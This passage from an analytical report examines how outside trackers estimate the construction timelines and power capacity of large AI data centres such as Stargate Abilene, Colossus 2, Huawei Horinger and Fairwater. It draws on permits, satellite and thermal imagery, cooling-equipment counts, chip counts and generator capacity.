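The New Mexico Supreme Court had meanwhile paused the permit case. *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit* (Salas, 2026) reports that the court lifted the pause on 17 September and rejected an environmental group's challenge. The department then had until 23 November to decide, according to an earlier report by News From The States.

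In October, Searchlight New Mexico's *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions* (2026) raised new questions about the fuel cells, reporting that state staff had noticed some estimated pollutant concentrations double in recent modelling. A day later the developers announced a redesign. Their press release, *Project Jupiter Microgrid Cuts Permitted Emissions by 35%* (WebWire), put the cut in greenhouse gases at more than 3 million tons a year.

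Construction of the power plant had not begun by the middle of that month (Gentin, 2026, *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues*). On 5 November, Gentin reported that the finished buildings still had no power (2026, *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter*). The state and the developers had jointly asked to postpone the permit hearing, which put the 23 November decision date in doubt. The developers had not sought a delay before.

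Oracle is considering trucking natural gas to Project Jupiter as an alternative to the pipeline (Gentin, 2026, *Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter*). Nexithon Technologies' *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (2026) puts the cost of trucked gas at four times that of pipeline gas. A large trailer of compressed gas carries very roughly 400 dekatherms, so supplying a first 100 MW would take about 40 deliveries a day, which is feasible, while replacing the whole pipeline would take about a thousand. Trucks could therefore bring forward first power without doing much to speed up the first gigawatt.

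Oracle's forecast of early 2027 now looks unlikely, since the campus still needed an air permit, a power plant and a gas supply in November. SemiAnalysis's forecast of 2029 could prove too late. Besides the trucks, a FERC certificate would let Transwestern use the courts to take the right to cross state land, under a 2021 US Supreme Court ruling. First power between late 2027 and 2029 fits the record better than either company's date.

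### What governments require companies to disclose

Official statistics fill few of the gaps. The US Energy Information Administration surveys grid-connected power plants of at least one megawatt each year and publishes details of their generators plant by plant. The survey does not cover microgrids with no grid connection. Utilities report their electricity sales in another survey, but by state and broad class of customer, which groups data centres with other businesses.

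Under a 2024 EU regulation, operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of installed IT power demand must report to a European database every year. They report energy and water use, floor area and installed power, among other things. The threshold is far below a gigawatt, so the rule covers every gigawatt-scale site in the EU. However, figures for individual sites are confidential, and the public sees only totals for each country and for the EU.

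Trackers lose most of their evidence about what will be built when permits are not online. Epoch AI notes that permit publication varies between American local governments and even more between countries, and that missing permits limit trackers most before construction starts. For a Chinese site such as Huawei's at Horinger, outsiders depend mainly on company statements and satellite images. The images are also less informative in China because substations there are often inside plain rectangular buildings. Outsiders can estimate what has already been built, but they have little evidence of how much power the site will eventually have.

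## Reading satellite, aerial and thermal images

Pictures taken from above show what a developer has built, but no single sensor can follow a site from bare ground to working computers.

### Choosing a sensor

An image's resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers. The European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images at 10 metres, enough to see a building but not a car. A commercial image at 30 cm has more than 1,100 pixels in the area covered by one Sentinel-2 pixel. The cooling towers on one of Google's Omaha buildings have fans 5.5 metres across, which is about half a pixel wide in a Sentinel-2 image and about 18 pixels wide at 30 cm.

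| Source | Resolution | How often | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2 | 10 m | About every five days | Cleared land, building shells, roofs |
| Commercial satellites | 30–50 cm | On order, with gaps of months in many archives | Cooling units, generators, substations, cars |
| Landsat, thermal | About 100 m | About every eight days | Heat from a whole campus |
| HotSat-2, thermal | 3.5 m | On order | Warm buildings and banks of cooling equipment |
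| Thermal drone | About 10 cm, depending on height | One visit at a time | Individual units that are running |

Cloud blocks the view of every satellite in the table. If it hides a site on two passes out of three, Sentinel-2 has about a 9 percent chance of getting no clear view for a month. The actual chance is higher because cloudy days come in runs. Radar satellites can see through cloud, and the Federation of American Scientists suggests testing them on data centres. Drones can fly below the cloud.

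Cost also limits how often a tracker can check a site. The Federation puts commercial images at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, and a recent high-resolution picture at hundreds to several thousand dollars. SynMax offers a thermal drone visit with analysis for $1,000 (*Beyond the Visual*, 2026). A sensible routine is to watch a site with free Sentinel-2 images until the roof is on, then buy sharper ones. Epoch AI does much the same, using free images to follow land clearing and 30 cm resolution images to count fans.

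### Telling a data centre from a warehouse

From above, an AI data centre is a very large building with a flat, pale roof, and so is a warehouse. Epoch AI looks for three things that together set the data centre apart:

- **Cooling equipment** stands on the roof or around the building, in rectangular units with fans on top. Cooling towers have a few large fans. Air-cooled chillers have many small ones, 24 per unit at Stargate Abilene, and the Federation warns that these are usually distinct only in images sharper than 30 cm.
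- **Backup generators** are plain, narrow boxes in an evenly spaced row beside the building. They have no fans on top, though exhaust stacks may be visible.
- **A substation** usually looks like a grey slab with metal frames, boxes and cables. In China and in hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates it may be inside a building.

Loading bays and trucks along a building's edges suggest a warehouse rather than a data centre. A factory may well have a substation and some cooling, and a substation next to a building may serve another customer, so one feature is not enough to identify a data centre.

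Gas turbines are larger than backup generators and have round exhaust stacks. In April 2025, photographs from an aeroplane showed 35 of them at Colossus 1, where xAI had permission for 15, according to the Federation. An October satellite image showed 12.

These signs work best when the tracker already knows roughly where to look. The Federation considers ordinary satellite images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch. It calls automated detection "primarily conceptual" because software would need many training images and would struggle to tell data centres from other industrial sites.

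### Following construction

The Federation's guide lists the visible stages as site clearing, layout of the halls, foundations, steel frame, roof, wall cladding, cooling and substations, and finally commissioning. Images of the foundations, taken before the roof covers them, can show where the rows of racks will go.

Cleared land is good evidence that a project is serious. In March 2026, SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026) counted 136 GW of energy projects with cleared land. Developers had cancelled only one of them, a 150 MW solar farm. But these projects could still fail later, as Crusoe's pause in Wyoming shows, and the cancellation rate for power plants may not apply to data centres.

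At Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, the Federation compared the developer Khazna's announcements with these stages. Khazna said on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground on a 100 MW data centre, and a Sentinel-2 image from the previous day shows the outline of the site and disturbed earth. On 21 April 2025 it reported that the "steel structures" were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations. Although the work could in theory have happened in the 18 days between, images from May to August show concrete and steel still going in, and the eastern end was still bare in August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". Its schedule also slipped, as it first planned to be operating by the third quarter of 2025 and then to complete a first phase in December 2026.

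### Turning milestones into dates

SynMax's Vulcan product automates part of this work. SynMax's *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did* describes the method as purely observational, without interviews or permits. SynMax records when the land is cleared and the first structure goes up, then applies a probability model built from the timelines of earlier projects. It also planned to score every project's visible progress weekly as 0, 1 or 2.

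SynMax doesn't publish the model, but its examples suggest that it adds a fixed number of days to a construction milestone. In five cases from April and June 2026, the median date for coming online is exactly 413 days after the first structure or the start of construction. Two of the five also have a full range, from 114 to 821 days after. SynMax described one of the five as moving unusually fast but gave it the same 413 days, so the median apparently ignores progress after the first structure. A sixth project, with cleared land but no structure, was given 639 days.

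These intervals can be set beside Epoch AI's assumption and some actual buildings.

| Latest visible milestone | Time until operation |
|---|---|
| Cleared land | 16 months at Abilene's first building; 21 months in SynMax's example |
| First structure | SynMax's median of 13½ months, with a range of 4 to 27 |
| Complete roof | Epoch AI's default of 5 months; about 8 months at Abilene's Building 4 |
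| Cooling installed | 3 months at Abilene's first building |

The Abilene figures cover the time until estimated full operation, while the default covers only the time until the first live load. A complete roof narrows the range of likely dates much more than cleared land does, but an error of three months is still quite possible.

SemiAnalysis dates the start of construction at hundreds of sites from satellite images, then applies each operator's usual build time to forecast six quarters ahead, according to TBPN Digest's *SemiAnalysis on the AI power crisis* (2026). This should work better than using one build time for every operator, as long as each keeps to its usual pace. SemiAnalysis says its data-centre model covers more than 5,000 facilities, so images of hundreds can support only part of it. Knuhtsen and colleagues urge analysts to go through each filing, which is the opposite of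 SynMax's approach.

SynMax's software can also miss a site altogether. *The Weekly Vulcan Report* (SynMax, 2026) corrects an earlier finding that nobody had cleared land for a 40 MW data centre near Glasgow. The land had been cleared in January 2026, but the plot was so small that the work fell below the detection threshold. The report mentions the company's "accuracy record" but gives no error rate. Small plots are less of a problem at gigawatt scale, though the software might still miss an extra building squeezed into an existing campus.

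### Heat as evidence of operation

A thermal camera measures how warm the cooling equipment is, so it can distinguish a running building from one that is finished but idle. The method detects use rather than energisation, because an energised substation with no load stays cool. SynMax nevertheless calls it a check on energisation.

The best public test case is DC01, a 50 MW building in Vineland, New Jersey. The computing company Nebius owns the chips, and Microsoft probably uses them. Several groups watched the building and disagree about when it started.

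| Date | Evidence | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2025 | Start date in the industry database IIR Energy | Operating |
| Mid-December 2025 | SemiAnalysis: satellite image with half the chillers missing | Incomplete |
| 9 March 2026 | SynMax: thermal drone finds the cooling equipment cold | Idle |
| 15 April 2026 | Epoch AI: satellite image with about 30 chillers | Able to cool 50 MW |
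| 3 June 2026 | SynMax: cooling equipment still cold | Idle |
| 25 June 2026 | SynMax: parts of the cooling warm, 25 of 62 generators hot | Partly running |
| August 2026 | Floodlight: at least 45 of 62 generators running | Higher load |

Epoch AI's *Microsoft-Nebius New Jersey* (2026) dates the start of operation to early 2026, based on the installed cooling, a company disclosure and SemiAnalysis's forecast. SynMax's flights make a June start more likely. SynMax's *Still Cold* (2026) reports that on 3 June the only warm surfaces were bare metal, concrete and roofing in the sun, and calls the absence of heat from the coolers "a definitive finding".

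That is a little too strong, because a few racks might not warm a roof full of coolers enough to notice, and each flight covers only one day. Floodlight's *One of East Coast's largest data centers accused of 'violating federal law'* cites maintenance logs suggesting that the first generator started in October, and neighbours had complained of noise since November. Those generators may have powered construction or tests. They stand about 500 metres from the halls, and SynMax's accounts of its first two flights describe only the halls. The evidence fits a start in June for most of the load, with perhaps some small-scale running before that. A June start is also a modest success for SynMax's model, whose median date of 29 April was five to eight weeks early. The model's range was nearly two years wide, so the start falling within it is only weak evidence of accuracy.

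The June readings are also ambiguous. SynMax interpreted patches of warmth at Vineland as a hall running at partial load, but in its *Vulcan Weekly Research* it expected the same pattern at two Stargate buildings to mean commissioning tests, which also warm the coolers. Repeated flights help tell the two apart, because a test ends after days while a working cluster stays warm. Floodlight's higher count in August makes a test unlikely at Vineland.

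Counting hot exhausts is easier than estimating how much power the generators produce. SynMax estimated that the 25 running generators produced 35 to 50 MW, an average of 1.4 to 2 MW each. But it also gives the typical rating as 1 to 1.5 MW, which would limit their combined output to between 25 and 38 MW.

Thermal images can also show that a unit started earlier than expected. At the Red Oak campus in Texas, IIR Energy listed one 52 MW unit as under construction and due to start on 28 February 2026, but SynMax's drone images showed it running on 21 January.

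Satellites could do this at sites where nobody can fly a drone, including those in China. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* says that one of the company's scenes covers 16 square kilometres and can show whether a whole facility is live or only one area. Landsat's 100-metre pixels blur a building together with its surroundings. SatVu (2025) released a 3.5-metre image of a bitcoin-mining data centre in Rockdale, Texas, and described the activity in it as "near-real-time". The image was probably about two years old, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, because the satellite that took it failed in December 2023. Its replacement, HotSat-2, was launched on 30 March 2026. Developments Today's *A new thermal eye on global energy infrastructure* reports that images SatVu released on 7 May showed energy facilities in Cuba,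 India and Australia. SatVu's ability to distinguish partial from full operation remains a vendor's claim until the company publishes readings from data centres whose load is known.

### Where images mislead

Some AI buildings lack obvious outdoor fans, the most useful sign for identifying them. Amazon's standard design is one example, though a single data centre of this type can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. A rule that requires visible fans would currently miss these buildings, and Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover them. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips pack more power into the same space.

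Misidentifying a site's cooling equipment can produce a worse capacity estimate than not seeing the equipment at all. At Fairwater Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and calculated 1.5 GW, which it rejected as unrealistic for a building of that size. Its current estimate for the site is 369 MW of IT power, about a quarter as much. Colossus 1 has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, so a tracker has to classify each unit before converting fan counts into megawatts.

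Images cannot identify a site's tenant either. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) puts the power of a site in Inner Mongolia at 221 MW but says only that ByteDance "possibly" owns and uses the chips.

Dates taken from images are uncertain, partly because a milestone happens some time before the first image that shows it. A tracker that buys one image every three months and uses its date will be about six weeks late on average. Trackers can also disagree about what they see. SynMax dates land clearing for DC01 at Vineland to 22 February 2025, while Epoch AI dates the start of clearing for the first two buildings there to 31 May 2024, almost nine months earlier. One may mean the first felled trees and the other a level plot. Measured to June 2026, the project took 16 months by SynMax's date and 25 months by Epoch AI's.

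### Huawei's Horinger campus

Images can help identify AI data centers when documents are scarce, as at the Horinger campus. Huawei has three zones there, West, South and North, with nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used cooling equipment to distinguish the AI buildings from the rest. One North building has three cooling towers and a few small chillers on its roof, and another has no visible cooling. South buildings have many more cooling units. AI servers need far more cooling than ordinary ones, so the North zone is unlikely to hold many. Its cooling had not changed for at least six months, which makes it less likely that the zone was simply unfinished.

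That left four apparently complete buildings, two in the West and two in the South. Cottier and Bye then looked for signs of use. One image shows what looks like water vapour above at least one cooling tower. In another, several fans have coloured "ghosts", which appear because a satellite records different colours a fraction of a second apart and a turning blade moves slightly in between. An ordinary satellite photograph can therefore show that a fan is moving, without a thermal camera.

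Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) lists the dated evidence.

| Building | Last entry before operation | First entry as operational | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, West | 24 February 2025 | 11 June 2025 | Complete structure, moving fans |
| 4, South | 5 March 2026, with a crane overhead | 12 May 2026 | Complete structure, moving fans, parked cars |
| 5, South | 12 May 2026, almost complete | 18 August 2026 | Complete structure, moving fans |

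The gaps are 107, 68 and 98 days, so the dates could be about six weeks late on average. They could also be too early, since fans can turn during tests or while most racks are empty. For Building 2, in the West, Epoch AI instead used a local government's announcement that a completion filing had gone through around 23 September 2026. It added three months for installing servers, which gives a projected start on 22 December.

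Cottier and Bye estimate that the cooling on the four buildings could support 286 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's site record gives 216 MW for the same buildings because it multiplies capacity by a reported rack occupancy of about 76 percent. That rate, which lowers the estimate by about a quarter, covers the whole Horinger New Area rather than Huawei's buildings specifically, and images can't verify it. The three buildings in operation account for 170 MW.

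The number and type of chips are much less certain. Huawei's documents suggest the servers are for training and running large models. Cottier and Bye inferred the chip types from sales estimates, assuming that chips enter use four months after they are sold. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000.

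Images are more reliable for ruling out a gigawatt of capacity. One unconfirmed report describes a second phase that could bring Huawei's Horinger site to 50 buildings, but in August 2026 only Building 6 was newly under construction. Epoch AI projects that the site will reach 351 MW when Building 6 opens in early 2028. Huawei would need about five more buildings of Building 6's size to reach a gigawatt. Earlier buildings took about two years on average from the start of the shell to operation, and at that pace the additional buildings could not be running before the second half of 2028.

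## Estimating power from cooling, chips and generators

A tracker that knows what equipment is at a site can estimate the site's power in megawatts from the heat the cooling can remove, the number of chips, or the electricity the supply can deliver. Each estimate is an upper limit on the power the computers can use, so if the estimates differ by more than estimation error, the site can run only as much as the lowest one allows.

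### From cooling

Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat, so cooling capacity is a guide to IT power. Epoch AI uses this formula:

> IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

It estimates each unit's capacity from its floor space and the number and diameter of its fans, using relationships found in the specifications of hundreds of products. It uses separate models for cooling towers and air-cooled chillers.

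The formula includes an overhead because the cooling equipment also has to remove heat from power supplies and lighting. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2* gives the rule of thumb that cooling uses 60 to 80 percent of the electricity that doesn't reach the computers, while electrical losses, lighting and offices account for the rest. At a peak PUE of 1.4, the rest is 0.08 to 0.16 MW per megawatt of IT power. The overhead is then about 1.08 to 1.16, so 100 MW of cooling supports 86 to 93 MW of computers.

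How hard the owner runs the equipment matters much more. According to Epoch AI, product specifications allow the true capacity to be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on the operating point. TechSpot attributes this range to fan speed. Trane's *1 GW AI Factory Reference Design*, a manufacturer's plan for a gigawatt site, includes spare chillers and runs the whole set below its limit because this uses less electricity for the same cooling. Each chiller can remove 850 tons of heat (a ton of cooling is 3.52 kW) but runs at 730. At that rate, removing a gigawatt of heat takes about 390 chillers. A tracker who counted them and used the maximum rating would overestimate the load by about 17 percent.

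Epoch AI demonstrates its model on Google's data centre in Omaha. In an aerial image of one building, it counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and reported that the model gave 210.5 MW of cooling. It then compared this with a flow of 144,480 gallons of water per minute in a permit document. By industry convention, three gallons per minute make one cooling-tower ton, which is 4.396 kW of heat:

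> 144,480 ÷ 3 × 4.396 kW = 211,700 kW, or about 212 MW

The model's estimate of 210.5 MW is within 1 percent of the permit figure, but the permit figure covers two buildings. NDEE's *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008*, a draft permit document from Nebraska's environmental regulator, lists 14 towers across Buildings 1 and 2, each with two cells, at 5,160 gallons per minute per cell. One building's seven towers can therefore remove about 106 MW of heat. Either the model overestimated by a factor of two, or its estimate also covers both buildings and the image caption is wrong. A wrong caption is much more likely, because Epoch AI attributes 158 MW of IT power to the two buildings together, or 79 MW each.

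Dividing 210.5 by 158 gives an overhead of 1.33, well above the range calculated earlier. A cooling-tower ton is a quarter larger than an ordinary ton because it allows for heat from the chiller's compressor, and removing that allowance would reduce the ratio to 1.07. The capacity is also somewhat uncertain because the conversion from the permit's flow rate assumes that water cools by 10°F (5.6°C) in the tower. If it cooled by 15°F, the same flow would remove 50% more heat.

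### From chips

The second method multiplies the number of chips by server power per chip, then by 1.14 to account for network and storage equipment. When Epoch AI lacks server specifications for a chip, it instead multiplies the chip's rated power by 1.74 to account for the rest of the server as well as network and storage equipment. It takes this factor from Nvidia's GB200 rack.

Stargate Abilene's power can be estimated from its chip count, because Epoch AI reports that the developer, Crusoe, disclosed 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs per building. At 1,200 watts per GPU, multiplied by 1.74, each building needs 104 MW of IT power. Using the figure of 2.18 kW per chip from Colossus 2 gives 109 MW. Crusoe's own figure was 103 MW.

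The method was less accurate for the later buildings. Epoch AI lists a total of 100,800 B300 chips for Buildings 3 and 4, which would need 115 MW per building at Colossus 2's 2.28 kW per chip. Oracle said six buildings had 618 MW, an average of 103 MW each, so this estimate is about 12 percent too high.

Epoch AI considers chip counts more reliable than cooling for estimating power, but harder to obtain. A chip count can check a power estimate only if it comes from the company or another outside source. Chip quantities labelled "Estimate" in Epoch AI's database usually come from dividing the site's IT power by the power per chip, so multiplying them by the power per chip just returns the original IT power figure.

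Amazon's New Carlisle campus cools its buildings directly with air, so there is no external cooling equipment to count and chips matter more in estimating its power. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* relies on satellite images, regulatory filings, chip efficiency and outside reporting. In October 2025 the head of Amazon's cloud business said about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. Epoch AI matched them to the seven buildings then open and their 398 MW, or 0.8 kW per chip.

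### From the power supply

The third method can be written as:

> IT power = (grid capacity + dependable output of generators) ÷ peak PUE

Dependable output excludes spare generators and falls on hot days, when gas turbines produce less. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reported seven turbines, totalling around 245 MW, at Southaven, the power plant for Colossus 2. With one turbine held back, the rest could supply 210 MW, or 150 MW of IT power at a peak PUE of 1.4. Epoch AI puts the first cluster at Colossus 2 at 239 MW, so running it at full load would have required more turbines or another source of power.

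Trackers can also miss generators that are away from the data centre. The Southaven plant is six miles from the computers. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues pointed out that a picture of the data centre shows neither turbines nor a substation, so a tracker who looked only at that site would have estimated its power supply at zero.

Batteries don't add to continuous supply. A battery that holds 400 megawatt-hours can deliver 100 MW for four hours before it has to recharge. R&D World describes the batteries planned for Abilene as storage for wind power, to be used when the wind drops.

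Diesel generators can still indicate load where the owner backs up the whole site. The Omaha permit lists 81 main generators and the maximum fuel use of each, which totals 591 MW of heat. If they convert 37 percent of that into electricity, which is typical for large diesel engines, they can produce 219 MW. Setting aside one in five as spares leaves 175 MW, and dividing by a peak PUE of 1.2 gives 146 MW of IT power. This is within 8 percent of Epoch AI's 158 MW, though a different allowance for spares would change the estimate.

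Estimating power from generators requires knowing which buildings they serve. According to NDEE, the original construction permit for Omaha allowed 176 main generators, more than twice as many as Google had installed for the first two buildings. *Westwood Solutions LLC*, a July 2026 notice from the Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment named for the applicant, proposes 76 more generators and 24 more cooling towers at the same site.

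### Six estimates for Stargate Abilene

Epoch AI collected six values for the total facility power of each building at Abilene. Some were direct reports and others came from its cooling and chip models. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, with a midpoint of 165 MW. Epoch AI chose 147 MW because it judged that value the most trustworthy and consistent, rather than taking an average.

Calculations from public figures, which need not be the same six, show how such a range arises.

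| Evidence | Calculation | MW per building |
|---|---|---|
| Company figure | 103 MW of IT power × 1.4 | 144 |
| Two substations | 1,200 MW ÷ 8 buildings | 150 |
| Chips | 50,000 × 2.18 kW × 1.4 | 153 |
| All ten gas turbines | 360 MW ÷ 2 buildings | 180 |
| Eight of the ten turbines | 288 MW ÷ 2 buildings | 144 |

The turbine rows assume that Crusoe sized the plant for Buildings 1 and 2, the two in its air permit application. The result is close to the other estimates if two turbines are spares, but it would be 162 MW with one spare. The turbines' capacity may also have little relation to the buildings' load. Cleanview quotes Crusoe as saying that the campus draws primarily from the grid, and R&D World describes the turbines as backup.

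Adding the capacity of Abilene's turbines to that of its substations would count some of the load twice. The sum, 1,560 MW, would imply 1,114 MW of IT power and make Abilene a gigawatt cluster by that measure, but Epoch AI puts the complete campus at 824 MW.

All six of Epoch AI's values put the total facility power of eight buildings above a gigawatt, with the lowest giving 1,112 MW. Dividing by 1.4 to get IT power gives between 794 and 1,086 MW for the campus, so by that measure only some of the values exceed a gigawatt. Oracle's September figure supports the lower part of this range, but it exactly matches Crusoe's earlier figure of 103 MW per building. Both companies may have taken the number from the same design, in which case they count as one source.

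An estimate based on a company's power figure also depends on whether the figure means IT power or total facility power. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that Epoch interpreted Oracle's "200 megawatts" in April 2026 as IT power, equal to about 300 MW for the whole facility. If the figure had meant total facility power, it would have been enough for fewer than one and a half buildings.

### The mistake at Fairwater Wisconsin

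Epoch AI estimated 1.5 GW for the first building at Fairwater Wisconsin when it mistook the air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and the size of the fans explains that figure. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center* reports 172 fans, each 20 feet (6.1 metres) across. If the 210.5 MW of cooling at Omaha covers two buildings with 28 fans in total, each fan provides 7.5 MW. A Fairwater fan has 23 percent more area, so at the same cooling per unit of area it would provide 9.2 MW, and all 172 would provide about 1.6 GW. This is close to Epoch AI's result and is further evidence that the Omaha figure covers two buildings. If it covered only one, the same calculation would give 3.2 GW for Fairwater.

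A cooling tower lets some of its water evaporate, which carries away far more heat than blowing air over a dry surface. Microsoft fills Fairwater's cooling loop once, during construction, and then recirculates the water. Epoch AI now estimates 369 MW of IT power for the building, or 2.1 MW per fan, and no longer lists the cooling model as evidence for the site.

Epoch AI rejected the 1.5 GW figure, but an estimate it did publish was also too high. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected that four buildings would use 3.3 GW by late 2027, at around a gigawatt each, and warned that these estimates were more speculative than Epoch AI's others. The current estimate for the first building is 443 MW including cooling, at a peak PUE of 1.2, which is less than half of the projected gigawatt.

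Grid records would have made the error harder to catch. MISO, the regional grid operator, was planning for 1,480 MW of Microsoft load in Mount Pleasant in 2026. Epoch AI expects the first two buildings to need about 884 MW in total when the second opens in early 2027. A tracker could have taken MISO's figure, which was a plan for the whole site, as confirmation of the 1.5 GW miscalculated for a single building.

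### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch AI had the true cooling capacity in two cases, and describes its estimates for them as near-perfect. Where it had another reference value, such as IT power calculated from a chip count, the cooling model's predictions were between 77 and 118 percent of that value. The result was similar for Colossus 2, where Epoch AI judged in September 2025 that the site's 121 chillers could support 200 MW, or 84 percent of the 239 MW it derived from SpaceX's filing.

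These results probably overstate the model's accuracy. The maximum error was higher before Epoch AI tuned the model using the reference data and theoretical considerations. A model should fit the data used to tune it, so the range is weak evidence about new sites. Many reference values are also estimates, so the comparison partly measures whether two methods agree. A better test would use sites left out of the tuning whose owners later disclosed their power.

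Estimates can also be wrong about what a building contains. In April 2026 an industry expert told Epoch AI that five buildings and a tent it had included in Meta's Prometheus cluster didn't belong there, an error that counting the fans more carefully would not have revealed. Removing the buildings and tent cut the projected computing capacity from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's changelog.

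### The chance that a site is over a gigawatt

An estimate of 1,037 MW is only just above the threshold, and its error is large. Calculating the probability that the true value is above the threshold requires an assumption about how the errors are distributed. Suppose they are log-normal, meaning that the logarithm of the ratio between the true value and the estimate follows a bell curve. Suppose also that the curve is centred on zero, so the true value is as likely to be above the estimate as below it.

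Epoch AI's overall accuracy figure, 80 percent of IT power estimates within a factor of 1.4, then means that 10 percent of true values are more than 1.4 times the estimate. On a bell curve, that point is 1.28 standard deviations from the centre. One standard deviation is therefore ln(1.4) ÷ 1.28, or 0.263, and the probability is:

> P(true IT power > 1,000 MW) = Φ(ln(estimate ÷ 1,000) ÷ 0.263)

Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations from the mean. For 946 MW, the logarithm is −0.056, which puts the estimate 0.21 standard deviations below the threshold, so Φ is 42 percent. The table applies the formula to Epoch AI's late-November estimates and to its earlier estimate for Colossus 2.

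| Site | Estimated IT power (MW) | Chance of exceeding 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, late November | 1,246 | 80% |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 | 56% |
| Colossus 2, 6 November | 946 | 42% |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 | 23% |
| Meta Prometheus | 676 | 7% |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 636 | 4% |

These probabilities are illustrative, and Epoch AI has not published them. They show that an estimate just above one gigawatt is only weak evidence that a site has reached that level. An estimate has to reach 1,400 MW before the chance is 90 percent. Adding up the late-November probabilities gives an expected total of 1.7 gigawatt-scale sites among the five, while counting the estimates above one gigawatt gives two.

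The calculation is misleading when a tracker has better information about a site than the general error rate reflects. Abilene's 23 percent is far too high, because Oracle disclosed the power of six buildings there. If the Abilene estimate has an 80 percent chance of being within a factor of 1.1 of the true power, the 23 percent falls to below 1 percent.

The New Carlisle estimate is uncertain partly because it depends on when buildings began operating. Epoch AI counts Buildings 17 and 18, which total 127 MW, as operational from 19 October 2026, based on a rule of thumb about roofs and an allowance for commissioning. If they were not yet running, the estimate would be 910 MW and the chance would be 36 percent.

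Ranking sites also introduces a bias. A site is more likely to appear at the top if its estimate is too high, so the estimates for the leading sites are probably too high on average. A log-normal curve greatly understates the chance of large errors because it doesn't account for misidentified equipment. It puts the chance of an overestimate as large as the one in Epoch AI's published figure for Fairwater's first building at about one in a thousand, and the chance of one as large as in the 1.5 GW figure at less than one in ten million.

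### Combining sources that share evidence

Averaging several estimates reduces error only to the extent that their mistakes are separate. For *n* estimates with equally large errors and a correlation of *r* between each pair, the standard formula is:

> error of the average = error of one estimate × √((1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n)

If six independent estimates are each within a factor of 1.4 of the true value four times out of five, their average is within a factor of 1.15 equally often. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 1.29, and adding more estimates with the same correlation cannot bring it below 1.27. Nobody has measured the correlation for data centres, but it is unlikely to be small, because different trackers use the same images, filings and reference designs.

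Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, for example, reports from satellite analysis that New Carlisle passed a gigawatt in March 2026. Epoch AI estimated that the site had 910 MW of IT power at the end of that month, or 1,092 MW with cooling, so the two agree if Cleanview meant total facility power. But both relied on satellite images, so their agreement is better evidence that the buildings were finished than of how much power each one uses.

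An alternative to averaging is to rank the sources and use the best one available. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) does this for a large set of AI data centres, using nine routes to a power figure in a fixed order. Reported IT power or validated site power comes first, followed by estimates from racks, floor space, buildings, partial rack data and chip counts. Power figures with an unclear meaning come last. The method does not choose a figure because it is the largest, and it multiplies by PUE only when the chosen figure leaves out cooling. Its low ranking of chip counts does not directly contradict Epoch AI's preference for them, because Epoch AI compares them with cooling equipment, which isn't among the listed routes.

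A fixed order is easy to apply to hundreds of sites, but it throws away the other evidence, which might have exposed a mistake. For a single large site, a tracker can do better:

1. Trace each figure to its origin, and treat figures with the same origin as one.
2. Convert them all to IT power for the same buildings on the same date.
3. Use the most direct figure as the estimate and the others as checks.
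4. If a check differs by more than a factor of about 1.4, look for a wrong label, boundary or type of equipment before averaging anything.

The power estimate for Colossus 2 in June 2026 combined a company filing with evidence from images. SpaceX's filing gave the size of the next expansion phase but did not show whether the expansion had happened. Adding that phase to the first two clusters gave about 830 MW of server power, or 946 MW of IT power. Epoch AI calculated from images that the cooling could support about 850 MW and the turbines about 900 MW, and concluded that the expansion was in place. Both figures are below the IT power estimate but within 11 percent of it, which is good agreement for methods this rough. If the cooling figure were exact, the site could not have run all of its computers at full power.

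## When Colossus 2 reached a gigawatt

In January 2026 Elon Musk called Colossus 2, xAI's second site in Memphis, the first gigawatt training cluster. Epoch AI now estimates that the site had 239 MW of IT power at the time. It passed a gigawatt of total facility power between April and June 2026, and a gigawatt of IT power between mid-June and late November.

### From cleared land to 1,246 MW

Epoch AI dates the build-out from satellite and drone images, which it checks against company disclosures.

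| Date | Evidence | IT power (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2025 | Crews begin clearing land beside an existing building | 0 |
| 8 September 2025 | 121 chillers in place, gas turbines not fully connected | 0 |
| 19 October 2025 | Turbines connected, battery site apparently complete | 239 |
| 13 January 2026 | First array of large dry coolers almost complete | 239 |
| 6 April 2026 | First array running, second about half complete | 490 |
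| 15 June 2026 | Cooling for about 850 MW of IT power, turbines for about 900 MW | 946 |
| Late November 2026 | New total in Epoch AI's summary of its data | 1,246 |

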